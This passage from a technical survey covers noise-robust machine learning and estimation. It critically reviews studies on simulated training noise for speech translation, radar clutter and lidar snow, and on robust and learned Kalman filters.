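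Training on a range of noise levels is safer than training on a single level. The range should extend somewhat past the worst level expected in use, with enough examples at the noisy end. How much performance is lost by mixing levels depends on whether the network can tell them apart. A linear model that receives only one reading cannot do this. If half its training inputs are clean and half have noise with half the signal's variance, it learns a slope of $0.8u$, when the best slopes would be $u$ for the clean inputs and $0.67u$ for the noisy ones. A network that receives an image can estimate the noise level from thousands of pixels and adjust, which may be why Han and colleagues' network lost only 0.6 points at 40 decibels with mixed training. The training noise should still have an upper limit, because if it hides the object completely, nothing in the image supports the label.

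Engineers should tune these choices on separate data and keep at least one kind of noise out of both training and tuning. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks that outperformed people on the noise used in training but were close to chance on another kind that looks much the same. Tests using only the training noise could not have revealed this failure.

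## Training on simulated noise fitted to real conditions

With generic noise augmentation, the engineer has to guess the type and level of the noise. The engineer can instead record noise where the system will work and build a simulator that reproduces the noise's main statistics, as the calibrated camera model did for dark photographs. The simulator can then generate as much training noise as needed from a short recording.

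### Building background sound in layers

Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, built a simulator of this kind for speech translation, in which a network turns spoken English into written Hindi or German. They fitted it to DEMAND, a public collection of background recordings from places such as kitchens, cafés and buses. The program works in six steps:

1. Estimate the power spectral density (PSD). Welch's method cuts the recording into short pieces, computes the power at each frequency in every piece and averages the results.
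2. Synthesise a steady background. Each frequency gets the measured magnitude and a random phase, and a few correction passes reduce any remaining mismatch with the PSD.
3. Vary the loudness. The program multiplies the background by $a(t) = \exp(\sigma_e u(t))$, where $u(t)$ is white noise after a low-pass filter and $\sigma_e$ sets the size of the swings.
4. Add transients, which are short bursts in a limited frequency band, at a chosen average number per second.
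5. Add background voices, using short clips from a separate collection of speech.
6. Scale the noise to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and add it to clean speech. Room echoes are optional.

Step 2 gives the noise the right colour but no heavy tail. A sum of many waves with random phases is close to Gaussian at every instant, so if the original recording contained clicks, step 2 turns their power into a steady hiss. The later steps have to restore the extreme values. Step 3 could do so in principle. If $\sigma_e$ is 0.5 and $u$ has a variance of 1, about 0.17% of samples lie beyond 5 standard deviations, some 3,000 times the Gaussian share. But in the settings that Patel and colleagues compared, the loudness took roughly ten seconds or longer to rise and fall. A short utterance therefore gets noise of almost constant loudness, and the scaling in step 6 cancels whatever level step 3 gave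 it, so most of the heavy tail must come from the transients and voices.

### Speech translation at an equal training budget

Patel and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained networks, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on 50 hours of English speech with Hindi translations, and changed only the added noise. The scores are BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation and has a maximum of 100:

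| Noise in training | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian | 30.0 | 46.5 |
| Pink, at 10 decibels | 34.0 | 47.6 |
| Recordings from 12 environments | 35.6 | 49.0 |
| Simulated | 35.5 | 49.0 |

This comparison very probably used clean speech, though the paper does not name the test condition. In a separate experiment, SeamlessM4T trained with the full simulator scored 48.9 on clean speech and 47.0 on noisy speech, and the 49.0 in the table is close to the clean score. If so, the table shows how noise training affects the translation of clean speech. Training with Gaussian noise lowered Whisper's score in the table by 4.2 points, but it may still have helped on noisy speech.

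White noise could do harm by masking consonants such as "s" and "f". Much of what distinguishes them lies above 4 kilohertz, where speech is weak. The recordings contain frequencies up to 8 kilohertz, so white noise puts half of its power above 4 kilohertz, while pink noise between 50 hertz and 8 kilohertz puts only about 14% there. However, Patel and colleagues give an SNR for the pink noise but not for the white Gaussian noise, so the Gaussian noise may simply have been too strong.

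Training on simulated noise scored about the same as training on recorded noise, which is encouraging, but there is only one score for each network and condition. In another of their experiments, scores from repeated runs of the same setting had a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points on noisy speech and 0.9 on clean speech. A difference of 0.1 points is therefore not meaningful, and the simulator's lead of about 1.5 points over pink noise is believable mainly because it appears with both networks.

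The experiments with parts of the simulator switched off are more informative, since they include noisy speech. With SeamlessM4T, matching the spectrum alone gave 45.1 on noisy speech, compared with 47.0 for the full simulator. Background voices probably account for most of the difference, since adding them raised the score from 46.5 to 47.9 in a separate set of runs. Whether the voices came in bursts or continuously made almost no difference. Adding room echoes lowered the score from 45.9 to 44.9, probably because the simulated rooms did not resemble the test conditions.

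Two things weaken the case that the full simulator specifically improves robustness. Its advantage over spectrum matching was nearly as large on clean speech (1.4 points) as on noisy speech (1.9 points). Much of the gain is therefore not specific to noise. It is also unclear whether the test noise was recorded or simulated. If it was simulated, the full simulator had an advantage because it produced training noise of the same kind.

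Patel and colleagues then tried nine combinations of settings. Their design allows the effect of each setting to be averaged over the others. For Hindi, the fastest changes in loudness gave an average word error rate of 44.3% in real noise, against 45.3% for the slowest. An average SNR of 20 decibels in training did no better than 10. For German, all nine combinations were within half a percentage point of each other. Once the simulator has the right ingredients, its exact settings seem to matter little. (Error rates this high are normal here, because a correct translation in different words counts as wrong.)

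### Radar clutter from a formula

Feintuch and colleagues trained a radar detector on clutter generated from the K-distribution, described earlier, instead of on recordings. A small shape parameter $\nu$ makes this clutter spiky. They varied $\nu$ between 0.1 and 1.5 and placed one to eight simulated targets in half of the training frames. The signal-to-clutter-plus-noise ratio (SCNR), which compares a target's echo with everything else in the frame, ranged from −5 to 10 decibels. One trained detector covered this whole range, so its user would not need to know the current conditions.

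Each input frame is a matrix of 64 samples from each of 64 pulses. A target's distance appears as a frequency along one side of the matrix and its speed as a frequency along the other. Each of the network's three blocks applies one fully connected layer to every row and then another to every column. The first block has about 140,000 weights, whereas a single fully connected layer between matrices of the same sizes would have over a billion. A final layer gives the probability of a target at each distance. A second copy of the network does the same for speed.

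Two targets then produce two distances and two speeds, which form four possible pairs. Feintuch and colleagues identify the correct pairs by multiplying the networks' probabilities by a conventional map of echo energy at each distance and speed. Each part performed poorly alone, because the map is full of clutter and the networks cannot pair distances with speeds.

The main baselines were two detectors that set their threshold from the energy in neighbouring cells. One averages all the neighbours, and the other discards the most extreme ones before averaging. Feintuch and colleagues allowed every detector 5 false alarms per 10,000 cells, or about one per frame. In their plots, the network had a higher detection rate than the baselines at most SCNRs, including for targets moving at nearly the same speed as the clutter. Its detection rate fell steeply at the lowest SCNRs. The conventional detectors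 missed some targets even when the echoes were strong, because one strong target raises the threshold in neighbouring cells.

They also tested whether a threshold set on mixed clutter keeps the same false-alarm rate when the clutter's spikiness changes. The network's rate varied much less than the rates of the two conventional detectors, although its design does not guarantee this.

The clutter in all these tests resembled the training data. The test values of $\nu$ were 0.2, 0.5 and 1, all inside the training range, and the correlation between pulses had the same form and width throughout. Feintuch and colleagues also tested on real clutter from Lake Ontario, but with networks trained on other recordings from the same radar. They held out whole files, so the test covered unfamiliar days and directions, and the networks again beat the conventional detectors at most SCNRs. This result supports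 training on recorded clutter, but it doesn't show whether a network trained on clutter simulated from the formula would work on real clutter.

### Later radar detectors

Chen, Sato and Peng (2026), in *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection*, come closer to answering that question. Their detector describes the echoes from each cell by the covariance matrix of successive samples. It combines the matrices of surrounding cells into one typical matrix and reports a target if the tested cell's matrix is too far from it. Computing the typical matrix usually takes many iterations, so they trained a small network to do it in one pass. They trained the network only on simulated clutter, then applied it to real sea clutter from the database that Feintuch and colleagues had used.

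Chen and colleagues tried six definitions of the typical matrix. On real clutter, the network detected targets better than the conventional calculation for three of them, about equally well for two and slightly worse for one. Simulated training therefore carried over to real clutter, at least for this narrow task. The network only has to learn a kind of averaging, which probably depends less on the exact clutter distribution than the whole detection decision does. Chen and colleagues did not include a network trained on real clutter, so it is unknown how much detection performance is lost by training on simulated data.

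Detectors that learn the whole clutter distribution have been compared with stronger baselines than the main ones Feintuch and colleagues used. Meena, Rouzoumka and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching*, trained a network to map simulated clutter and receiver noise to a standard Gaussian, so that a target shows up as an unusually large value. In heavy-tailed clutter, a classical detector with a robust covariance estimate found more targets than the network when echoes were weak. The network matched it at medium echo strength and found slightly more targets at the highest. The network was also about 90 times faster. It achieved these mixed results under favourable conditions, because the training and test clutter came from the same formula.

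*Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter* learns from recorded clutter without targets instead of using a formula. The researchers set the threshold on separate clutter for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the rate stayed near 1% on another recording. This test is easier than it sounds because the sea can hardly have changed between the two recordings, which were made 22 seconds apart according to the time stamps in their file names.

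### Simulated snow for laser scanners

Snow cannot simply be added to a laser scan like background sound, because it creates false points, removes real ones and weakens the rest. Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026), in *ReaLiTy and LADS*, handle this in two stages. A physical model of light scattering first decides which points disappear and where flakes produce false ones. A network then predicts the brightness of each point from its distance, the angle at which the beam hits the surface and the reflectance of the material. During training, a second network tries to tell these brightness values from real ones. A further penalty keeps them close to the physical estimate

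$$I = \frac{M\cos\theta}{R}\,e^{-2\alpha R},$$

where $M$ is the reflectance, $\theta$ the angle, $R$ the distance and $\alpha$ the attenuation per metre.

Anand and colleagues converted clear scans from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, into snowy ones. They trained the same object detector, PV-RCNN, on several mixtures and tested it on real snow from CADC, the Canadian recordings that Yang and Bos also used. The scores are average precision:

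| Training scans | Cars (KITTI) | Pedestrians (KITTI) | Trucks (KITTI) | Cars (nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clear | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 4,000 simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 26.4 |
| 2,000 clear, 2,000 real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| 2,000 simulated snow, 2,000 real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 | 37.8 | 36.7 |
| 4,000 real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 | 47.9 |

For cars in the KITTI version, training on simulated snow closed about half of the performance gap between training on clear scans and training on real snow. Training on real snow alone still gave the best result in every column of the table. Anand and colleagues conclude that simulated and real scans complement each other, but each mixture contained only 2,000 real scans, compared with 4,000 in the real-only set. The table has no result for 2,000 real scans alone, so it is unclear whether adding simulated scans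 helped. They also did not train on all 4,000 real scans plus simulated ones, which an engineer with that much data would want to try.

Part of the gap also has causes other than snow, because the clear scans come from different scanners and cities than the test scans, while the real snow scans come from the same ones. In Yang and Bos's tests, the snowflakes in CADC scans made almost no difference to detectors trained on scans without them, so unfamiliar flakes are unlikely to explain a gap of 41 points. The simulated snow may help partly because its brightness values and missing points make the scans look more like CADC's. Adapting the clear scans to the CADC scanner without adding snow would be a useful control.

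### Prior knowledge and real data

The speech simulator needs a correct list of ingredients but no formula for the noise distribution. The recordings need no labels and can be short. If the noise is steady, one minute provides 120 half-second pieces, enough to estimate the power at each frequency to within about 9%, or 0.4 decibels. Rare sounds require longer recordings. A one-minute recording has a 90% chance of missing a crash that happens once in ten minutes on average, and a simulator fitted to a recording without the crash would leave it out.

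Engineers may not have to record every kind of place either. Patel and colleagues found that the noise spectrum of a bus correlated at 0.92 or higher with that of every other environment in their set of 12. With three prototypes (a café, a laundry room and a car), every environment correlated at 0.97 or higher with its nearest prototype. Fitting the simulator to any one of the three gave nearly the same average word error rate in real noise, between 44.5 and 44.9%. This suggests that a few well-chosen recordings can represent many environments, although places with similar spectra can still differ in their clicks and voices.

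Simulating noise from a radar formula requires no recordings, but the engineer has to trust the formula and choose the range of each parameter. Feintuch and colleagues varied $\nu$, which controls the clutter's spikiness, over a fifteenfold range but kept the correlation fixed. In their simulation, the correlation between pulses falls to about 0.37 after 4.5 milliseconds, while real sea clutter at this wavelength often stays correlated for around 10 milliseconds. They also drew the clutter power independently for each 3-metre stretch of water, although a long wave affects several neighbouring stretches. Clutter can therefore differ from the training data even when its $\nu$ is within the training range.

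ReaLiTy needs the most information: a physical model of snowfall, labelled clear scans, the reflectance of the surfaces in them, and real snow scans for the brightness network to imitate. The snow scans don't need object labels, which are the most expensive part to produce. But if the snow scans came from CADC, the simulated data already contained information about the scanner used in the test, and the method would probably do less well for a scanner with no recordings in snow.

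### When conditions leave the fitted range

A fitted simulator reproduces only the effects its designers included. ReaLiTy's physical model, for instance, covers snow in the air, but Yang and Bos's results suggest that snow lying on cars matters at least as much for detection. Simulating more snowfall would not correct that omission. An error in a parameter is easier to handle because the engineer can widen the range around the measured value, which worked for the camera noise models. Added variety still needs checking, because echoes that did not match the test conditions made speech translations worse.

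There is little direct evidence about performance outside the fitted range. Patel and colleagues report no test on an environment excluded from the fitting, and Anand and colleagues report detection scores for snow but not for their simulated rain. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how learned radar detectors lose accuracy when the clutter changes and often remain confident in their wrong answers. A detector might report an average confidence of 90% while being right much less often, so an engineer who relies on its confidence would overestimate its performance when conditions move outside the fitted range.

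The safest way to test whether training on simulated noise works in new conditions is to hold back complete conditions before fitting the simulator, as Feintuch and colleagues did with their recorded files. For speech, this means leaving out a whole environment, and for a laser scanner, a whole winter or a different vehicle. If performance collapses on the held-out condition, the engineer can compare the spectrum, extremes and correlations of its noise with those of the simulated noise to see which the simulator gets wrong.

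## Filters that combine noisy readings over time

A radar that follows an aircraft measures its position many times, so the system can check each new reading against earlier ones. The standard method for this is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Its equations assume white noise with a known covariance, and engineers have adapted them to other kinds of noise with fixed rules and with neural networks.

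### Predict, compare, correct

The filter works with a model of the motion and a model of the sensor:

$$x_t = Fx_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = Hx_t + n_t.$$

The state $x_t$ lists the quantities to estimate, such as position and velocity. The matrix $F$ describes how they change between readings, and $H$ picks out what the sensor measures. The process noise $w_t$ represents unpredictable changes in the motion and has covariance $Q$. The sensor noise $n_t$ has covariance $R$.

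At each step the filter first predicts the state and the covariance $P$ of its own error:

$$\hat x_t^- = F\hat x_{t-1}, \qquad P_t^- = FP_{t-1}F^{\top} + Q.$$

It then forms the innovation $e_t$, which is the reading minus its predicted value, and the covariance $S_t$ that the innovation should have:

$$e_t = y_t - H\hat x_t^-, \qquad S_t = HP_t^-H^{\top} + R.$$

Finally, it corrects the prediction by the innovation multiplied by the gain $K_t$:

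$$K_t = P_t^-H^{\top}S_t^{-1}, \qquad \hat x_t = \hat x_t^- + K_te_t, \qquad P_t = (I - K_tH)P_t^-.$$

Mortada, Falcon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recursive KalmanNet* that the Kalman filter has the lowest mean squared error of any linear filter when the noise is white and its covariance is known. If the noise is also Gaussian, no filter of any kind has a lower error. For nonlinear motion or sensors, the extended Kalman filter uses the same equations with Jacobians in place of $F$ and $H$.

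### One bad reading

Suppose the state is a single drifting number, and the predicted variance and the noise variance are both 1. The innovation variance is then 2 and the gain is 0.5, so a reading 20 units above the prediction moves the estimate by 10. The formula for $P_t$ does not contain the reading, so the variance falls to 0.5, as it would after any reading. The filter's standard deviation is then 0.7, although its estimate is wrong by about 10. If the process noise has a variance of 0.5, the gain stays at 0.5, and each later accurate reading halves the error.

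The simplest protection is to clip the innovation. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt2$, so clipping at three standard deviations limits the innovation to 4.2 and the resulting change in the estimate to 2.1. A reading 2,000 units off would then have no more effect than one 20 units off.

Clipping also slows the filter's response when the object itself jumps. After a jump of 20 units, the ordinary filter reduces the error to 2.5 in three readings, but the clipped filter still has an error of 3 after eight. *A Robust State Filter Against Unmodeled Process And Measurement Noise* (Liu, 2026) describes the same trade-off for filters that give odd readings less weight. Liu enlarges the predicted variance when recent innovations are bigger than expected, which raises the gain again.

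Discarding outliers altogether makes the trade-off sharper. Nadeem, Ali and Tahir (2026), in *NIR-EKF*, derive a rule that drops a reading when

$$\frac{e_t^2}{S_t} \ge \ln(1+\phi)\left(1 + \frac1\phi\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the assumed variance of an outlier divided by $S_t$. With their setting of one million, the limit is 3.7 standard deviations. In simulated tracking, the rule was about as accurate as other robust filters and needed less computing time. After a real jump of 20 units in the example above, however, it would discard 54 correct readings. Only then would the predicted variance, which grows by 0.5 at each step without a correction, be large enough for the next reading to pass.

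### Coloured noise

Clipping does not help against slow noise, because an offset that builds up gradually never produces a large innovation. The filter follows the offset and also underestimates its own error, because its equations assume that the noise is independent from one reading to the next. For example, after 1,000 readings of a constant quantity with a noise variance of 1, the filter computes a variance of about 1/1,000 for its estimate, or a standard deviation of 0.03. If neighbouring noise values have a correlation of 0.9, the true variance of the estimate is about 19 times as large, as in the earlier averaging example, and the standard deviation is 0.14.

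The repair is to add the noise to the state. Noise with this correlation follows $n_t = 0.9\,n_{t-1} + u_t$, where $u_t$ is white with a variance of 0.19, so the enlarged model is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ n_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_{t-1} \\ n_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ u_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad y_t = x_t + n_t.$$

All the remaining randomness is white, so the standard equations apply again. They now give the right variance, because subtracting 0.9 times the previous reading from the current one leaves $0.1x + u_t$, which is equivalent to a reading of $x$ with independent noise of variance 0.19/0.01, or 19. When the state is constant, the reported uncertainty changes but the estimate hardly does, because the plain average was already close to the best available. When the state moves, the gain changes too.

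Engineers often use a cruder method and enter a larger $R$. Mortada and colleagues mention this practice for satellite positioning, where the atmosphere makes the errors of successive readings similar. Setting $R$ to 19 gives the right variance after many readings of a constant, but it overstates the error variance of the first reading 19-fold, and the filter reacts too slowly when the object moves.

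The enlarged model needs a correlation measured beforehand, for instance from a stationary sensor, and some way to separate the noise from the signal. If both drift at the same rate, the filter can recover only their sum from a single sensor. Drones usually have a second sensor. In *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation*, Majewski and Żugaj (2026) use a state of 19 numbers that includes the slowly drifting offsets of three accelerometers and three gyroscopes, and separate position readings allow the filter to estimate these offsets.

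### Student-t and skewed noise models

For heavy tails, the filter can replace the Gaussian noise model with a Student-t distribution. Because such noise is Gaussian with a random variance, the filter estimates a separate variance for each reading. In one dimension, with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, it replaces $R$ by

$$R_t = R\,\frac{\nu + r_t^2/R}{\nu + 1}, \qquad r_t^2 = (y_t - \hat x_t)^2 + P_t,$$

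then recomputes the gain and the estimate, and repeats until they settle. With 4 degrees of freedom, the reading 20 units off ends up with a variance of 79. The gain drops to 0.0125 and the estimate moves by 0.25, compared with 2.1 for the clipped filter. The filter also reports a variance of 0.99 instead of 0.5, which is correct, because the reading has contributed almost no information.

A Student-t distribution is symmetric, but some sensors err mainly in one direction. A radio signal that bounces off a wall, for example, makes a distance look too long. Yu, Xiu and Palomar (2025), in *Robust Filtering and Learning in State-Space Models*, use the asymmetric Laplace distribution, with density

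$$f(n) = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{|n-\mu| + (2p-1)(n-\mu)}{2\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ is the peak and $\sigma$ the scale. When $p$ is below 0.5, the longer tail is on the right. This distribution is also Gaussian noise with a random variance, except that the mean now shifts along with the variance. The resulting filter is a Kalman filter that sets both for each reading:

$$R_t = 2\sigma r_t, \qquad \text{mean}_t = \mu + (1-2p)\,r_t,$$

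where $r_t$ is the root-mean-square residual, now measured from $\mu$. In their main test the fitted $p$ was 0.22, which means that a reading far too low pulls on the estimate about 3.5 times as hard as one far too high.

In that test, 80% of the readings had small errors centred on zero and 20% had large errors centred on 2. The new filter was more consistent than a skewed Student-t filter, and it outperformed the symmetric Student-t and Laplace filters. A Huber-type filter and one that estimates $R$ from recent innovations generally did even worse. A particle filter, which represents the state by many random samples, was very accurate, but it was given the true noise distribution and took about 60 times as long.

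Part of the advantage probably comes from the readings' average error of 0.4. The symmetric filters assumed an average of zero, whereas the skewed model could absorb the offset. A Student-t filter with one extra parameter for a constant offset would have been a useful control. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues found that a Student-t method lost much of its accuracy when the true noise had a different distribution, mainly because it estimated the degrees of freedom badly. Their own method came close to a reference that used the true noise in each case. However, they fitted it to the first half of every series, so the noise never changed between fitting and testing.

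### The iteratively saturated filter

All these methods distrust the reading. A large innovation can equally mean that the prediction is wrong, and Yang and Boyd (2025), in *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering*, allow for both. They choose the state $x$ that minimises

$$\varphi\left(\lVert (P_t^-)^{-1/2}(x - \hat x_t^-)\rVert;\,\lambda_x\right) + \varphi\left(\lVert R^{-1/2}(y_t - Hx)\rVert;\,\lambda_y\right),$$

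where $\varphi(\cdot\,;\lambda)$ is the Huber loss with threshold $\lambda$. With infinite thresholds, the solution is the ordinary Kalman estimate. An exact solution takes an optimisation program at every step, so they use a few steps of a scaled gradient method that starts from the prediction:

$$x^{(k)} = x^{(k-1)} + K\,\mathrm{sat}_y\left(y_t - Hx^{(k-1)}\right) + (I - KH)\,\mathrm{sat}_x\left(\hat x_t^- - x^{(k-1)}\right).$$

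Each $\mathrm{sat}$ function shortens any vector longer than its threshold. The first step is a Kalman update with a clipped innovation. Here $\lambda_y$ is measured in standard deviations of the sensor noise, whereas the earlier example used those of the innovation, so a threshold of 3 would allow a move of 1.5 instead of 2.1. The second step adds the clipped pull back towards the prediction. If the gain has settled to a constant, an engineer can compute it in advance, and each update needs only a few matrix-vector products.

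The tests simulated a vehicle and a chain of three chemical reactors. In both, a tenth of the readings had 100 times the usual noise variance, and sudden disturbances hit the object itself equally often. The comparison included the weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF), which gives surprising readings less weight. These are the root-mean-square errors:

| Filter | Vehicle | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
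| Ordinary Kalman filter | 4.55 | 2.46 |
| WoLF | 3.50 | 1.79 |
| Saturated, one step | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| Saturated, two steps | 3.19 | 1.25 |
| Saturated, three steps | 3.15 | 1.21 |
| Exact Huber solution | 3.15 | 1.56 |

Without outliers, the two-step filter was modestly worse than the ordinary one, by 7% on the vehicle (1.50 against 1.40) and 15% on the reactors. The 30% gain on the vehicle may overstate the two-step filter's advantage, because Yang and Boyd apparently gave the ordinary filter the noise variance of normal readings, which is 5. The average variance including outliers is 54.5, and a Kalman filter with that value would have given every reading less weight, so the outliers would have distorted its estimates less. Each figure also comes from a single simulated run of 1,000 steps.

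Surprisingly, three approximate steps beat the exact solution on the reactors, and the one-number example suggests why. The vehicle thresholds of $\lambda_x = 0.1$ and $\lambda_y = 1.8$ limit the prediction's pull on the estimate to 0.1 and the outlier's to 1.8, so the exact solution lies at 19.9, very close to the outlier. Two steps from the prediction reach only 1.75. In this case, stopping early protects the estimate as much as the Huber loss does, so the thresholds suit only the number of steps for which the engineer tuned them.

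### Learning the gain

In the first example, clipping the innovation at 4.2 has the same effect as lowering the gain from 0.5 to 0.11 for that reading. A network that chooses the gain could in principle learn such a rule from data. *KalmanNet* (2021) keeps the prediction and correction steps but replaces the formula for $K_t$ with a recurrent neural network, which carries memory between steps. The network's inputs include the innovation, the previous correction and the change since the last reading. KalmanNet needs neither $Q$ nor $R$, but training it requires recordings with known true states. On linear systems, it matched the Kalman filter's minimum error. When both used a wrong motion model, KalmanNet's mean squared error was 3 decibels lower.

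KalmanNet gives no error covariance, and the usual formula cannot supply one, because $(I - KH)P^-$ is correct only for the optimal gain. If a network outputs a gain of 0.9 in the one-number example, that formula gives a variance of 0.1, while the true value is 0.82. Mortada and colleagues therefore use Joseph's formula, which holds for any gain that does not depend on the current noise:

$$P_t = (I - K_tH)P_t^-(I - K_tH)^{\top} + K_tRK_t^{\top}.$$

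Recursive KalmanNet computes the part of the error covariance $P$ that comes from the previous covariance, and uses a second network for the part that depends on the unknown $Q$ and $R$. Training minimises $\epsilon^{\top}P^{-1}\epsilon + \ln\det P$, where $\epsilon$ is the error of the estimate. This loss penalises large errors and covariances that are too small or too large.

They tested it on an object moving along a line at nearly constant speed. The mean squared errors, in decibels, are for increasing ratios of sensor noise to process noise:

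| Filter | 20 dB | 30 dB | 40 dB | 50 dB | 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with the true variance of each reading | −28 | −21 | −14 | −6.9 | 0.1 |
| Kalman filter with the average variance | −26 | −18 | −11 | −3.9 | 3.4 |
| Cholesky KalmanNet, an earlier learned filter | −20 | −17 | −11 | −4.8 | 2.4 |
| Recursive KalmanNet | −26 | −19 | −12 | −5.1 | 2.3 |

Recursive KalmanNet beat the Kalman filter that used the average variance by up to 1.2 decibels, or about a quarter less squared error. It closed at most 40% of the gap between that filter and the unattainable first row.

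The noise that Mortada and colleagues call heavy-tailed is only slightly so. It switches at random between two Gaussians, one with ten times the variance of the other, and the wider one occurs 60% of the time. About 38 readings in a million lie beyond 5 standard deviations, compared with 0.6 for a Gaussian and 3,200 for the Student-t distribution in the first section. The comparison also includes no Student-t or Huber filter, so it does not show that the extra decibel requires a network.

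The average of $\epsilon^{\top}P^{-1}\epsilon$ tests the reported uncertainty, and should equal 2 for a state of two numbers. Recursive KalmanNet scored between 1.9 and 2.2. Cholesky KalmanNet scored between 3.2 and 27, and a score of 27 means its actual errors were nearly four times as large as it reported. The ordinary Kalman filter scored 2.0 throughout, so Recursive KalmanNet's calibration is an improvement only over Cholesky KalmanNet.

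Calibration also suffered when the noise changed. A French follow-up, also titled *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), trained the filter on one kind of sensor noise and tested it on another. The estimates stayed close to those of the optimal Kalman filter, but the learned covariances did not always match the actual errors. When they don't match, a navigation system that weights its sources by their reported uncertainty would give this filter the wrong weight.

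*Adaptive KalmanNet* (2023) handles changing noise by using a second network to adjust its main network according to an estimate of the current noise. After training on only four pairs of noise variances, it also worked on others, including with exponentially distributed noise. Part of this generalisation is easier than it sounds, because multiplying both $Q$ and $R$ by 100 leaves the best gain of a settled linear filter unchanged, so only changes in their ratio are really new to the network. The experiments varied the level of the noise more than the weight of its tails. *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) includes data with 100 times the assumed noise variance, but only the extended Kalman filter used that assumption, so the result is weak evidence of how learned filters handle noise shift.

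### A learned filter on an unseen system

Majewski and Żugaj give a network much less freedom. They start from the Sage-Husa filter, which estimates the noise variances as it runs. Since the innovation should have covariance $HP^-H^{\top} + R$, each innovation provides a rough estimate of $R$, and the filter mixes it into the old value:

$$R_t = (1-d)R_{t-1} + d\left(e_te_t^{\top} - HP_t^-H^{\top}\right).$$

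A similar formula updates $Q$. The rate $d$ is hard to choose. In the one-number example with $d = 0.01$, the reading 20 units off still moves the estimate by 10, because the new variances take effect only at the next step. The same reading raises $R$ from 1 to 5 and $Q$ from 0.5 to 1.5. These changes lower the next gain to 0.29, so an accurate reading then reduces the error from 10 to 7.1 instead of 5. Adaptation therefore slows recovery from an isolated spike, although it is the right response to a lasting rise in noise.

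The proposed filter uses a recurrent network to set a separate $d$ for each variance at every step. The network's inputs are the innovation divided by its expected size, the expected size itself, and the gain. The other equations are unchanged.

Majewski and Żugaj trained this filter and three other learned ones on the Lorenz system, a standard set of chaotic equations, with 5% of the readings drawn from noise of five times the normal variance. They then tested them on a different chaotic system, the Rössler system. The sensor there measured distance and angle instead of two coordinates, and 10% of the readings had ten times the normal variance. The table gives average errors over 10,000 runs:

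| Filter | Training system | Unseen system |
|---|---|---|
| Network adds a correction to the estimate | 0.428 | 2.845 |
| Network rescales the gain | 0.434 | 2.838 |
| Proposed: network sets the adaptation rates | 0.527 | 0.493 |
| Variational filter, estimates $R$ by a fixed rule | 0.641 | 1.172 |
| Extended Kalman filter | 0.652 | 2.894 |
| Sage-Husa, $d$ near 0.01 | 0.684 | 2.255 |
| KalmanNet | 0.694 | 29.792 |
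| Sage-Husa, $d$ near 0.05 | 0.838 | 3.118 |

The two filters with the lowest errors on the training system ranked fifth and fourth on the unseen one, only slightly ahead of the extended Kalman filter, which has no learned parts. The proposed filter rose from third to first, and KalmanNet failed completely. Choosing a filter by its error on the training system alone would therefore have missed the one that did best on the unseen system.

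The size of the proposed filter's lead is less certain. Its error of 0.493 comes from a single trained network. Over 100 trainings from different starting weights, the median error on the unseen system was 0.527, but the mean was 0.872 because a few networks performed very badly. Majewski and Żugaj describe the proposed filter's error as an order of magnitude below that of the closest classical adaptive filter, but that filter's error of 2.255 is less than five times as large, and the variational filter was closer still. However, the averages leave out runs with errors above 100, which were more common for the variational filter (5.4%) than for the proposed one (2.2%).

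The test also changed the motion, the sensor and the noise together, so we cannot tell from it how much of the damage the noise shift caused. If the angle readings kept their nominal variance of 2 rad², their standard deviation was 81 degrees. Readings that noisy are nearly useless, so the test would favour any filter that soon gave them little weight.

On recorded drone flights with artificial noise added to the position readings, the proposed filter had an average position error of 0.09 metres, against 0.53 for the best of three classical filters. When the position readings stopped for two seconds, its error was 0.46 metres, against 2.39 for the best classical filter. The classical filters started with an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.22 metres, while the added noise apparently reached 1 metre, with outliers of up to 5 metres. Tuning $R$ by hand would probably have narrowed the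 gap. The test covered only three flights of ten seconds each. Majewski and Żugaj left out the other learned filters because they expected those filters to diverge.

### Learned gains or fixed rules when the noise shifts

A fixed rule limits how far a filter moves, however heavy the tail of the noise. The clipped filter in the first example never moves by more than 2.1, whether the outliers follow a Student-t or a Cauchy distribution. KalmanNet's gain has no such limit, and its output could be anything when it meets a kind of spike that was absent from training.

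Fixed rules work less well when the noise level changes, because their thresholds are multiples of an assumed standard deviation. If the ordinary noise in the example becomes ten times as large and $R$ stays at 1, about two thirds of normal readings exceed the clipping limit, even if the predictions are as good as before. An adaptive estimate of $R$ fixes this, and a network seems well suited to deciding how quickly to adapt. The drone study supports dividing the work this way. Even when Majewski and Żugaj applied the network trained on drone flights to the Rössler system, one of the two chaotic systems, its average errors were between 0.52 and 0.86.

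None of these studies compares a learned gain with a Student-t or saturated filter while changing only the noise, and none of the simulations uses coloured sensor noise. Until such a comparison exists, the fixed rules are safer when the sensor's outliers are unpredictable and the motion model is well understood. A learned gain is easier to justify when the motion model is wrong and the training recordings cover the conditions of use. The correction $K_te_t$ from a learned gain can still be capped at the distance the object could plausibly have moved. The cap would stop a single wild reading from shifting the estimate far, but would also slow recovery after an outage.

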